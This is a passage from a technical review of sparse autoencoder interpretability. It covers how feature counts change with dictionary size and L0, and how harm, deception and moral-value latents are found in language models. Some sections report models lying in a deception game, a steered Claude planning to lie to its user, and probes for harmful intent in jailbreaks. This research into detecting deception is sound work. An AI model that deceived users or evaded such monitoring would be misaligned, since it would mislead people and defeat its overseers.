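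Stitching is good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, but weaker evidence about which dictionary, if any, is complete. The largest dictionary for GPT-2 had 98,304 latents, and its error was still about 5% lower than that of one half its size.

### Taking a latent apart

Some reconstruction latents had a high cosine similarity with several latents in the smaller dictionary, which ordinary splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. A dictionary with three latents for colours and three for shapes needs two active latents to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine combinations needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

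To look for such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the dictionary directions of the first. Its inputs were the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it had to rebuild each from a new dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", about four at a time. The latent for Albert Einstein came apart as

$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx a_1 m_{\text{science}} + a_2 m_{\text{fame}} + a_3 m_{\text{space}} + a_4 m_{\text{German}} + a_5 m_{\text{electricity}} + a_6 m_{\text{E}},$$

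where each $m$ is the direction of a meta-latent, each $a$ is its strength, and the last meta-latent responds to words that start with a capital E. Each of these directions also helps to rebuild other latents. The latent for rugby similarly contains sports, references to Ireland and words starting with "R", so the parts mix meaning, association and spelling.

A latent's meta-latents are specific enough to identify it fairly often. Given their descriptions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. But they explain only 55% of the variance among the 49,152 directions, so they leave much of the difference between latents unexplained.

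This shows that many latents in a large dictionary are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the meta-latents are, because what a meta-SAE learns also depends on its dictionary size. A meta-SAE with one meta-latent, trained on the eleven narrow harm latents, would learn their average, which accounts for 82% of each direction's squared length. It would therefore recover the general "harm" direction that the large dictionary had dropped. With eleven meta-latents, it could copy the eleven latents without recovering that direction. Leask and colleagues say that neither of their methods identifies canonical units or the right dictionary size, and advise choosing a size to suit the task.

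### Covering a circle

Fraud and threats are distinct kinds that can be counted, but other concepts vary continuously or have values arranged along a curve. In GPT-2, Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in a 768-latent dictionary that was close to the average of the latents for individual days in a 49,152-latent dictionary. Split latents like these could be alternatives within a category or corners that span a small subspace. Weekdays seem to be both, since the seven alternatives lie around a circle in a plane.

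Suppose the activations for a concept lie anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers it with $n$ evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The best a latent can do is to reproduce the activation's projection onto its direction, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$ at an angle $\theta$. The worst-placed activation lies halfway between two neighbouring latents, at an angle of $\pi/n$, so the worst-case squared error is

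$$\sin^2(\pi/n).$$

| Latents | Worst squared error | Average squared error | Rank of their directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.146 | 0.050 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 0.013 | 2 |
| 32 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 2 |

Doubling the number of latents cuts the error to about a quarter, but no finite number brings it to zero. Getting the worst-case error down to 0.0001 takes more than 300 latents. But if two latents can be active at once, four of them, pointing up, down, left and right, reconstruct the whole circle exactly. So a two-dimensional concept can have 4 latents or 300. Covering a continuous range with many narrow latents is called tiling.

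An L1 penalty also favours tiling. With the four latents at right angles, total activity averages 1.27 around the circle, while a single well-placed latent needs at most 1. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove this more generally for a concept that fills a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the penalty is weak enough, adding any new direction within those dimensions lowers the loss, even when the dictionary can already reconstruct every point. Their proof assumes ideal activities and doesn't cover designs that fix the number of active latents.

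They also bound how many latents tiling takes. If at most $k$ latents may be active for the concept, with $k$ less than $d$, then keeping the distance between activation and reconstruction below $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$C\,(1/\varepsilon)^{(d-k)/k}$$

latents, where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. For the circle, $d = 2$ and $k = 1$, so halving the distance doubles the bound. With $d = 5$ and $k = 1$, halving the distance multiplies it by 16. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the concept needs only $d$ directions.

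### Tiling in a growing dictionary

If common concepts can use up latents without limit, a larger dictionary may use its extra latents to tile those concepts instead of representing rarer ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) work out when this happens. A feature manifold is a concept whose activations form a curve or surface, such as a circle. In their model, the $i$-th most common concept occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a concept with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. An optimal dictionary puts each new latent where it lowers the total loss most.

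If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents for the same concept soon bring little benefit, and the number of concepts with a latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large covers only five times as many concepts. Even a single manifold can limit coverage. In one simulation, the most common concept was a manifold and all the others needed one latent each, yet a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million concepts.

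The shape of the manifolds determines whether real dictionaries are in this position. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, low enough to be worrying. But when they let the distance from the centre vary, as it would if a concept could be weakly or strongly present, the latents stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A likely reason is that a latent switches on above a fixed threshold, and a threshold that selects a narrow arc of strong activations misses the weak ones in the same direction.

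They consider varying strength the more realistic case and think it is probably the strongest argument against the problem. Public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B also don't contain large numbers of latents that point almost the same way, which would be the clearest sign of tiling. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired. They leave the question open.

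An experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi suggests that the number of latents used to represent a concept can depend on L0. On artificial data with known subspaces, they counted the latents that supplied 90% of the reconstruction within each subspace. A 16-dimensional concept used about 32 latents, or two per dimension, at an L0 of 64, but 647 at an L0 of 32. Four-dimensional concepts stayed near 8 latents at both settings. The count for the larger concept differed about twentyfold even though only a training setting had changed, so it was not a reliable measure of the concept's complexity.

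### Capturing a manifold or shattering it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) tested which of these outcomes occurs in a language model. It says a dictionary captures a manifold if a small fixed group of latents, no more than the number of dimensions in the manifold's subspace, can reconstruct all of it. With a suitable constant vector, two latents could capture the circle of weekdays, both active on every day at strengths that vary around the circle. Seven latents, each active on a different day, would shatter it. Dilution is in between, with many overlapping latents active on each day and no small group sufficient to reconstruct the circle.

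The first experiment used artificial data built from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, with about four present at a time. Dictionaries with an L0 near four came closest to capture. A lower L0 led to shattering, and a higher L0 led to dilution.

For Llama-3.1-8B, they trained dictionaries of five designs on layer 19, with 64 to 256 latents active per token, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension. The dictionaries had therefore diluted the manifolds, even though the activations formed smooth curves in a few dimensions.

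Individual latents responded to small stretches of a curve, and some weekday latents responded mainly to one day. Most dictionaries had latents for the last digit of a year, each active for one year in every ten, and others for the decade. The curves also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions shifted smoothly between the two. This is good evidence that the model uses positions between the days, which a list of seven latents, one for each day, would obscure.

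Bhalla and colleagues also tried to regroup the latents that a concept had been split into. Grouping latents by the cosine similarity of their directions failed. A statistical model of which latents fire together and which exclude each other, adjusted for how often each fires, worked better. On a dictionary for Llama, it recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text that nobody had been looking for. They regard such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the pattern of joint firing less clear.

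Stitching relies on cosines, so their failure is a problem for it. Suppose a small dictionary has three latents at right angles for a three-dimensional concept, and a larger one adds a latent midway between them. The new latent's cosine with each of the three is 0.58, so stitching would classify it as novel at a threshold of 0.7, although it adds no dimension. The 35% of novel latents could therefore include some that tile concepts the smaller dictionary already covered.

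### Training that limits fragmentation

If the loss causes the fragmentation, a different loss might prevent it. Matryoshka autoencoders put their latents in a fixed order. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents whose first 2,048 also had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all five reconstructions, so early latents can't rely on later, narrower latents to represent what they miss.

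The eleven harms show why this can work. Consider the case where a dictionary has twelve latents and the first must also reconstruct on its own. If that latent is general, its squared error alone is 0.227. If it represents only fraud, it doesn't help reconstruct the other ten kinds, and the average error is 1.14. Both dictionaries can reach zero error with all their latents, so the sum of the two errors is lower for the one with a general latent.

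On Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, a Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design. It used one latent on average to represent the first letter of a word, instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance among the Matryoshka dictionary's directions and 55% among the standard design's, so the Matryoshka latents share less with each other, but still a good deal.

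The count becomes less sensitive to the dictionary's total size. On almost every measure, Matryoshka dictionaries held steady or improved as they grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000. But the count now depends on the nested sizes. If the smallest group for the eleven harms has four latents rather than one, four narrower groupings reconstruct as well as any other choice, so training no longer favors keeping a single general latent. In Bussmann and colleagues' comparisons, three nested groups gave more absorption than five, while ten gave slightly less but reconstructed worse. Weighting the full dictionary's error more heavily also brought back some of the absorption.

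Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoders address continuous concepts more directly by replacing single latents with groups of directions. The encoder selects a fixed number of groups for each token, and any number of directions within a selected group can be active, so one group can represent a circle without tiling. A penalty also shrinks directions that a group doesn't need.

The main test on GPT-2 used 4,096 groups of six directions. For each family, such as weekdays or colours, it took the group that best detected the family and measured how well the group's six numbers identified the particular day or colour. Accuracy was 86%, compared with 69% for the best standard design with up to six latents. Absorption across these families fell from 46% to 24%, though part of that drop comes from scoring six directions as one unit. Replacing the real activations with the reconstruction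 worsened the model's predictions slightly more than with the standard designs, and written descriptions of the groups predicted their activity less well than descriptions of ordinary latents did.

In Mistral-7B, another open model, only 8 groups responded to the names of months, compared with 77 latents in an ordinary dictionary, but that is still several units for a concept that looks like a ring. The result also depends on the group size the researcher chooses. With two directions per group instead of six, family absorption in GPT-2 rose to 43%, almost as high as in the ordinary dictionaries. The extra penalty does not reliably recover the true dimension either, since artificial one-dimensional concepts still had an effective rank of 4.2 in their groups. A group can also merge concepts that a person would count separately, as one group in GPT-2 did by responding to days, months, years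 and seasons.

A third approach keeps the architecture unchanged and penalises redundant latents. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this consistency regularisation in *C²R*. For each latent, the method finds the one with the most similar direction. It then measures how strongly each of the two fires across a batch of texts by taking the square root of its summed squared activations. The penalty adds these two values and multiplies the result by the squared cosine between the directions.

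Suppose a concept appears at strength 1 in 100 texts. One latent that covers them all has a value of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. Two latents that cover 50 each have a combined value of $2\sqrt{50} \approx 14.1$. An L1 penalty would be 100 in both cases, so it wouldn't favor one latent over two. The cosine factor prevents a penalty on unrelated latents. It is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for two of the eleven narrow harm latents, while the penalty is zero for a general latent and specific ones at right angles to it.

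With 100 latents active per token on Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues reduced absorption from 0.19 to 0.066 and the average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour from 0.33 to 0.10, without worsening reconstruction. Matryoshka dictionaries had less absorption, at 0.036, but slightly worse reconstruction. The number of latents per first letter changed little, from 1.10 to 1.04, with overlapping confidence intervals.

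Both improvements depend on the weight of the penalty. As Jin and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 10, absorption fell steadily from 0.19 to 0.04 without levelling off. They chose 5 because reconstruction was worse at 10. This choice is sensible, but it means the remaining overlap depends on how much reconstruction error the researcher will accept. The penalty could also push apart two concepts that the model represents in similar directions, and such pairs may well be common among kinds of harm.

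### Retraining with another seed

A canonical list would also have to be unique. The simplest test is to train the same autoencoder twice on the same data, changing only the random seed and so its starting weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports this test on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents, where only 30% of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. Designs that fix the number of active latents depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also reports that the overlap is often below 50%, but notes that broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

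Smaller dictionaries are much more reproducible. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 92% of latents had a match under another seed in a dictionary of 512 latents, 87% in one of 4,096 and 55% in one of 32,768. Many latents also survive a change of size. In the dictionary of 4,096, 73% of latents had a match in every larger dictionary, and the figure was the same with a different seed. A sizeable part of a dictionary therefore doesn't depend on seed or size, even if the total number of latents does.

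Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared. The mean was about 75%, but most latents reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions were more likely to mention fragments of words. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

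The unstable latents were more than noise, because directions that summarised them in one dictionary summarised the unstable latents in another about as well. Different seeds therefore divided up much the same region of the space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues call this region lower-rank, but its effective rank was still around 60% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable latents.

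Manifolds offer one explanation for the mismatches in these studies, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. Rotating all the latents around a circle gives an equally good tiling with the same loss. But a circle with four or more evenly spaced latents could not produce these mismatches, because every direction in its plane is within 45 degrees of some latent. That means a cosine of at least 0.707, which is above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. The concepts would need three or more dimensions, where the gaps between latents can be wider.

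Studies also define a match differently. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only dictionary directions, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also reports a stricter count, in which the encoder's directions must pair up the same way and pass the same threshold. Percentages from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

When concepts are closely related, latents from two seeds can match without covering the same concepts. If four latents cover the eleven harms, there are 145,750 ways to divide the harms among them, all with the same squared error and almost the same sparsity penalty, so two seeds could easily produce different groupings. But any two latents in this family have a cosine of at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as reproduced, even a fraud latent matched with a threat latent.

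## Danger, deception, bias and ethics in dictionaries of different sizes

The San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew, but no case of splitting is as well documented for harm or deception. To show that a value concept splits, a researcher has to find its latent in one dictionary, take a larger dictionary for the same layer of the same model, and identify the latents that cover the same cases. Most studies of value concepts use only one dictionary size, so they can show that a model has many latents for harm, but not that these latents replaced a broader one.

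### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues produced the best-known catalogue of latents related to bias, deception and dangerous content. To find these latents in their dictionaries, they usually ran a prompt about the concept and inspected the latents most active on it, sometimes excluding those also active on a contrasting prompt. To test how a latent affected Claude's behaviour, they fixed its activity at a chosen level, often several times the highest value in their data, while Claude responded.

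| Latent | Dictionary size | Effect of fixing it at a high level |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1 million | Claude planned to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 1 million | Claude admitted that it could not forget a word |
| Openness and honesty | 1 million | Claude gave an accurate answer in the same test |
| Awareness of gender bias | 34 million | Claude used female pronouns for a nurse and discussed the profession's history |
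| Scam emails | 34 million | Claude wrote a scam email |
| Manipulation, treacherous turns, biding time | 34 million | No separate results |
| Biological weapons | 34 million | No separate result |

They also found a general harm latent, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine and Claude had written only "I" in reply, this latent contributed more than any other to the next word being "cannot". They don't say which dictionary it came from, but the description closely matches a latent in their appendix from the 1-million-latent dictionary.

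Templeton and colleagues did not trace any of these latents across dictionary sizes as they did for San Francisco. They came closest with internal conflict, when they mapped its neighbours in all three dictionaries, but they didn't count how many latents replaced the original. Some neighbours concerned trade-offs, others legal conflict, and others guilt and reluctance.

In the appendix's longer list, biological weapons look like a case of splitting. One latent from the dictionary of 1 million responds to biological weapons and warfare. Eight from the dictionary of 34 million respond to related subjects, including smallpox, terrorists' use of biological agents and accidental releases. This resembles the growth from one to eleven for San Francisco, and splitting probably explains part of the increase. However, the list is a selection of interesting finds. It doesn't compare the latents' directions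 or include any latents from the dictionary of 4 million. The smallpox latent, for example, could have split off from a latent for infectious diseases. Two of the eight also have almost the same description, about modifying viruses to spread more easily, so we can't tell from the descriptions alone whether they represent different things.

Treacherous turns are harder to classify. The smallest dictionary has one latent for betrayal and another for things that seem benign but are dangerous. The largest dictionary has latents for treacherous turns and for biding time, which could be narrower versions of these or could represent concepts the smallest dictionary missed. Comparing the latents' directions, as in the stitching experiments, would give some evidence, but the published list includes only names and descriptions.

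The largest dictionary also still has broad latents, including one that responds to violence, illegality, discrimination, sexual content and other unethical material. Under Dorrell's condition, an optimal dictionary could have such a latent only if it did not activate in some cases that narrower latents cover. This latent may have such exceptions that its short description omits, or the dictionary may not be optimal.

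### How common a concept must be

Under the frequency rule, the threshold for a concept to get its own latent is roughly one over the number of live latents. This is about one in a million tokens for the smallest of the three dictionaries and one in 12 million for the largest. Templeton and colleagues derived the rule from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they ran a prompt that ended with its name and took the five most active latents. Claude described these latents, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept. When they rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

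These concepts were all single words with one main meaning, so a text search could count them. A text search can't count treacherous turns, because a story can contain one without using the phrase, so applying the rule to them is an extrapolation. If passages about an AI that behaves well until it can seize power made up one in 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents, eight times as many as the largest one had, before it was likely to have a latent for them.

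The treacherous-turn latent that Templeton and colleagues found covers a more common kind of betrayal, of which an AI turning on its developers would be a rare special case. The texts that activate it most include complaints about companies that change course after an acquisition, websites that add advertising once they dominate a market, and prosecutors who break their word after a guilty plea.

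A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own in the dictionary. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similarly, a latent for AI and one for betrayal could together represent an AI's treacherous turn.

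The number of latents for a value concept therefore partly measures how much people write about that harm. Racism is a common subject online, and at least four latents in the appendix respond to racist views, claims or slurs. A rarer but more serious harm might have none. The count also depends on how often the harm appears in the autoencoder's training text, which the researcher chooses. The training text for these dictionaries contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, so it had no examples of an assistant lying to a user in that format.

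### Toxicity at two dictionary sizes

*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of dictionary sizes for a value concept. It steered Gemma toward less toxic output using the directions of the best-performing latents from two dictionaries, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000. Toxicity scores were 0.062 higher with the larger dictionary, on average across two layers and several steering strengths. Combining latents from the larger dictionary to undo the split narrowed the gap to 0.01, and the text stayed fluent.

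Splitting would explain both results. In the family of eleven harms, the direction of a single narrow latent has a cosine of 0.89 with the shared part $p$, while the sum of all eleven directions has a cosine of 0.99. If the part specific to each harm were as long as the shared part, the cosines would be 0.71 and 0.96. Some of the steering from one narrow latent therefore goes toward whatever is specific to that kind of harm. Adding the latents together makes the specific parts small relative to the shared one.

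But adding several imperfect versions of a direction tends to average out their errors, so the combined direction would improve whether the errors came from splitting, tiling or a badly chosen L0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one latent from the larger dictionary works less well and that its neighbours supply what is missing, but weaker evidence that a single toxicity latent split into those particular neighbours.

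### From zero to 1,160 safety latents at one size

A count can also change greatly while the dictionary size stays the same. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. All their dictionaries had 20,480 latents. They trained five of them on the output of layer 17's MLP, one of the layer's two main components, and varied only L0.

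| Latents active per token | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. A sixth dictionary, with an L0 of 200, used the residual stream, the running total that the layers add to and pass on. It had 505 safety latents, fewer than half as many as the MLP dictionary with the same L0.

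Describing every latent in every candidate dictionary would have been expensive, so Weng and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose one. They wrote 10,000 pairs of queries, each consisting of a query with a sensitive concept and a version with the concept removed but the wording otherwise as similar as possible. For each latent $k$, they calculated the share of the $n$ pairs in a domain in which it was active on the first query and off on the second:

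$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{C,i}\,(1 - Q_{D,i}).$$

Here $Q_{C,i}$ is 1 if the latent is active on the query with the concept and 0 otherwise, and $Q_{D,i}$ is defined the same way for the query without the concept. The five dictionaries in the table had 130, 406, 215, 25 and 3 latents with a value above 0.25. These figures rise and fall with the final counts, so the shortcut works well for choosing among dictionaries of this kind.

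Weng and colleagues attribute the decline above an L0 of 200 to the small part of the activation space that safety topics occupy. They say that as more latents become active at once, fewer of them represent rare topics. This is plausible, but the count of zero may have a simpler cause. At an L0 of 2,000, about a tenth of the 20,480 latents are active on every token, so few could indicate any one subject. Either way, the model's activations didn't change, so a count of zero can't mean that the model failed to represent violence or terrorism.

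The most productive dictionary also had the least accurate labels. Weng and colleagues tested each label by having a language model use it to predict when the latent would be active. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.29 at an L0 of 200, compared with 0.37 at an L0 of 20.

Weng and colleagues' total of 1,758 safety latents covers five layers. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the same concept could appear in the total up to five times. They also trained the dictionaries on queries and responses about the same four domains. By the frequency rule, this should produce more latents for these subjects than ordinary web text would. The total doesn't cover deception, since they list deceptive alignment among the subjects that a later version could add.

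The criterion for a "safety latent" also affects how many are found. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. They used one dictionary of 16,384 latents and ranked each latent by how differently it responded to preferred and rejected answers. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and only the 32 rated 5 counted as safety latents.

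The paper's top-ranked latent was broad, and GPT-4o described it as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Its score of 0.59 is positive, which by the paper's definition means that it was more active on the preferred answers, usually the safer ones. If the sign is right, the label is incomplete at best, and the latent may respond to refusals that mention harmful material.

Each study kept its dictionary size fixed, so neither shows features splitting or new concepts appearing as size increases. They show that the number of safety latents depends on L0, the part of the layer, the training text and the definition of a safety latent. A difference in counts between two public dictionaries of different sizes can be attributed to size only if all of these are the same.

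### Moral foundations

A similar problem arises for ethics in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. The study covers five of the six moral foundations, omitting liberty. For each one, it took the difference in means between about 200 short scenarios of moral violations and a similar number that only broke social conventions. It then found the ten latents at each sampled layer whose directions were most similar to this dense direction, and GPT-5.1 described them from the web texts that activated them most.

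In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some care latents responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress. The example for physical suffering comes from layer 23 and the one for emotional distress from layer 19, so they belong to separate dictionaries trained on different activations. Both dictionaries have about 131,000 latents, and the study has no smaller dictionary in which to look for a general care latent. The result shows that care has recognisable parts in the model, but not that a larger dictionary split a general care latent into them.

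GPT-5.1 could not confidently label any latents for loyalty. The researchers attribute this to the limited sample of 50,000 web documents, and their steering results support this explanation. Adding a foundation's dense direction to the activations shifted the model's answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Since there were 14 models and only two failures, the loyalty direction worked in at least 12 models. A count of labelled latents would be zero for loyalty, even though loyalty has a direction that changes behaviour.

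The researchers also steered with the ten latents most similar to the dense direction. The effect matched or exceeded that of the dense direction in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. The experiment scaled the ten directions to the same length and added them up, so it changed the activation along a single direction. The result therefore does not show that a moral foundation consists of ten separate parts.

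That single direction can be close to the dense one even when no individual latent is. Suppose each of the ten latents has a cosine of $c$ with the dense direction, and the rest of each latent's direction is at right angles to the rest of every other's. The cosine of their sum with the dense direction is then

$$\frac{10c}{\sqrt{10 + 90c^2}}.$$

With $c = 0.3$, this is 0.71. The researchers chose the latents for their similarity to the dense direction, so it isn't surprising that the sum has a similar effect. It is harder to explain why the sum often had a larger effect, but the difference in means may include accidental features of the scenarios, such as their settings, which the selected latents leave out. The result is good evidence that these latents contain something relevant to each foundation, but weak evidence about how many latents it takes to represent one.

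### The same request in a different format

Even within one dictionary, the latents that represent a harmful request can change with the text around it. Mei and Ma call this "redistribution" in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026). They tested 27 public dictionaries for eight language models, using 1,000 prompts. They added irrelevant context, reformatted the request, or made small edits to punctuation and wording. In all 27 dictionaries, changing the context or format had a larger recurring effect on the latents than the small edits did.

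To see whether this matters for safety, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's latents to recognise harmful prompts. The classifier for Gemma 3 4B gave weight to 415 latents and the one for Llama 3.1 8B to 862. When they altered the prompts without changing the underlying request, between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions changed.

They then looked for the latents responsible. For each prompt and type of alteration, they selected up to 20 latents that changed strongly and in a consistent direction across five altered versions. On ten further versions, these latents accounted for 43% of the total contribution to changes in the score for Gemma and 56% for Llama. Restoring them to their original values corrected about 72% of the classifiers' errors on the altered prompts. Latents selected for a different type of alteration accounted for only 33% for Gemma and 44%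 for Llama, so which latents are affected depends partly on how the prompt was altered.

The comparison is between prompts rather than dictionary sizes, so it shows neither splitting nor the discovery of new concepts. But it does show that a researcher who identifies the harm latents with plain requests could miss some that become important when the same request is surrounded by irrelevant text. The totals of 415 and 862 also shouldn't be treated as the number of parts in the concept of harm, because a classifier gives weight to any latent that helps with its training examples, including those for topic or style, and a stronger penalty on its weights would leave fewer latents.

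Mei and Ma restored the values only inside the classifier and did not change the model's activations. Their results therefore concern what an observer can read from the latents, and the model may use different latents to produce its response.

### Harmful intent from a few latents or one direction

If harm had a reliable latent of its own, that latent should make a good detector. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea in 2025 by training probes to recognise harmful intent in jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, and then testing the probes on new jailbreaks. They expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than a dense probe, which uses every entry of the activation, because the smaller probe would have fewer accidental patterns to learn.

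Dense linear probes detected harmful intent nearly perfectly, even on the new jailbreaks, while probes that relied on a few latents did worse. Because a linear probe reads a single direction, this means harmful intent was available along one direction in the activations, but the dictionary had no latent that detected it equally well.

Splitting would produce this pattern, as the eleven harms show. Suppose half of all texts are harmless and the other half are divided equally among the eleven kinds. A detector that flags a text when any of $k$ narrow latents is active gets every harmless text right, along with $k/11$ of the harmful ones. Its accuracy is

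$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{22}.$$

One latent detects harm with 55% accuracy, five with 73%, and only all eleven together with 100%. The projection onto $p$ is also 100% accurate, as is the general latent in a dictionary that has only one latent for harm. As the dictionary grows, the number of latents needed to detect harm rises from one to eleven, but one direction is still enough.

The example also suggests why a small set of latents might fail on new jailbreaks. If each narrow latent responds only to the private part $q_i$ of its own kind of harm, a twelfth kind would activate none of them, even though it would still have a projection of 1 onto $p$. The DeepMind result could also have arisen because the dictionary left some of the relevant information out of its reconstruction, or because the latents were mixtures of unrelated features. Repeating the test at several dictionary sizes, with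 L0 held fixed, would help to separate these explanations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar outcome across a wider range of classification tasks. Probes on latents sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

Latents seem to have an advantage when there are very few examples. Templeton and colleagues chose seven latents that successfully steered Claude, then tried to replace each with a difference in means computed from one or two texts on each side. The replacement worked about as well for two of them, gender bias and agreement, but failed for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and self-improving AI. With so few texts, the difference in means also picks up many accidental differences between them. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler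 method could work as well or better with more examples. The DeepMind result is consistent with this, although it concerns detection rather than steering.

### Latents labelled "deception"

For deception, the main doubt is whether the labels identify the right latents. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested this with a game in which a model could win by lying about which faction it belonged to. All 38 models lied. The researchers then examined latents in public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama that automatic methods had labelled as related to deception. These latents were seldom active during the lies, and turning them up or down didn't stop the lying.

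Such labels don't reliably indicate when a model is lying, but they may still describe text accurately. A label based on the passages that activate a latent most strongly can show that deception is usually present when the latent is active, but not that the latent is active whenever deception is present. Templeton and colleagues measured the first property for several latents in Claude and found the second much harder to measure.

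Weng and colleagues give a small example of the same gap. They asked Qwen about the main function of 20 pornographic websites and monitored three latents that normally track such sites. The three latents were barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently classified it as adult content.

The deception latents in Claude's largest dictionary mostly concern other people. Their descriptions include people who trick others, institutions that mislead the public and people who lie about what they have done. A model can use these latents when reading about deception without using them when it lies. In the experiment with the forgotten word, the relevant latent was labelled "internal conflict". Templeton and colleagues found it by checking which latents were active just before a false answer, and a search for the word "deception" would have missed it. This result comes from one prompt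 on one model, but it suggests that starting from the behaviour is a better way to find relevant latents than searching their labels.

Absorption could also explain why the deception latents were rarely active, if a narrower latent, perhaps for bluffing or hidden identities, activates on the lies in the game instead. Or the dictionary could lack a suitable latent because its training text contained few examples of a model lying strategically.

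In a second scenario in *The Secret Agenda*, about insider trading, the combined activity of many unlabelled latents did separate groups of responses. This makes it less likely that the dictionaries had lost all the relevant information, although the groups may have differed in topic or wording as well as honesty.

The method that Chanin and colleagues used for first letters could distinguish these explanations. A researcher would train a probe to recognise the model's own lies, find lies on which every labelled deception latent is off, and check which other latents supply the probe's direction. If a few narrow latents consistently supply it, absorption is the likely cause. If the direction is mostly in the dictionary's reconstruction error, relabelling its latents would not help.

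## Principal components and what they count

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. It does not use a dictionary, so neither dictionary size nor L0 can affect its result. The number of components still depends on the researcher's choices, mainly which vectors to include, whether to subtract their average first, and how much of the variation the components must cover.

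### Three inputs and two ways to count

The first principal component is the direction along which the vectors' squared projections have the largest sum. The second is the direction with the largest sum among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. The variance $\lambda_k$ of component $k$ is proportional to its sum. Most analyses first subtract the average vector, a step called centring, so that the projections measure differences from the average. Without centring, they measure distance from the origin, though researchers use the term "variance" in both cases.

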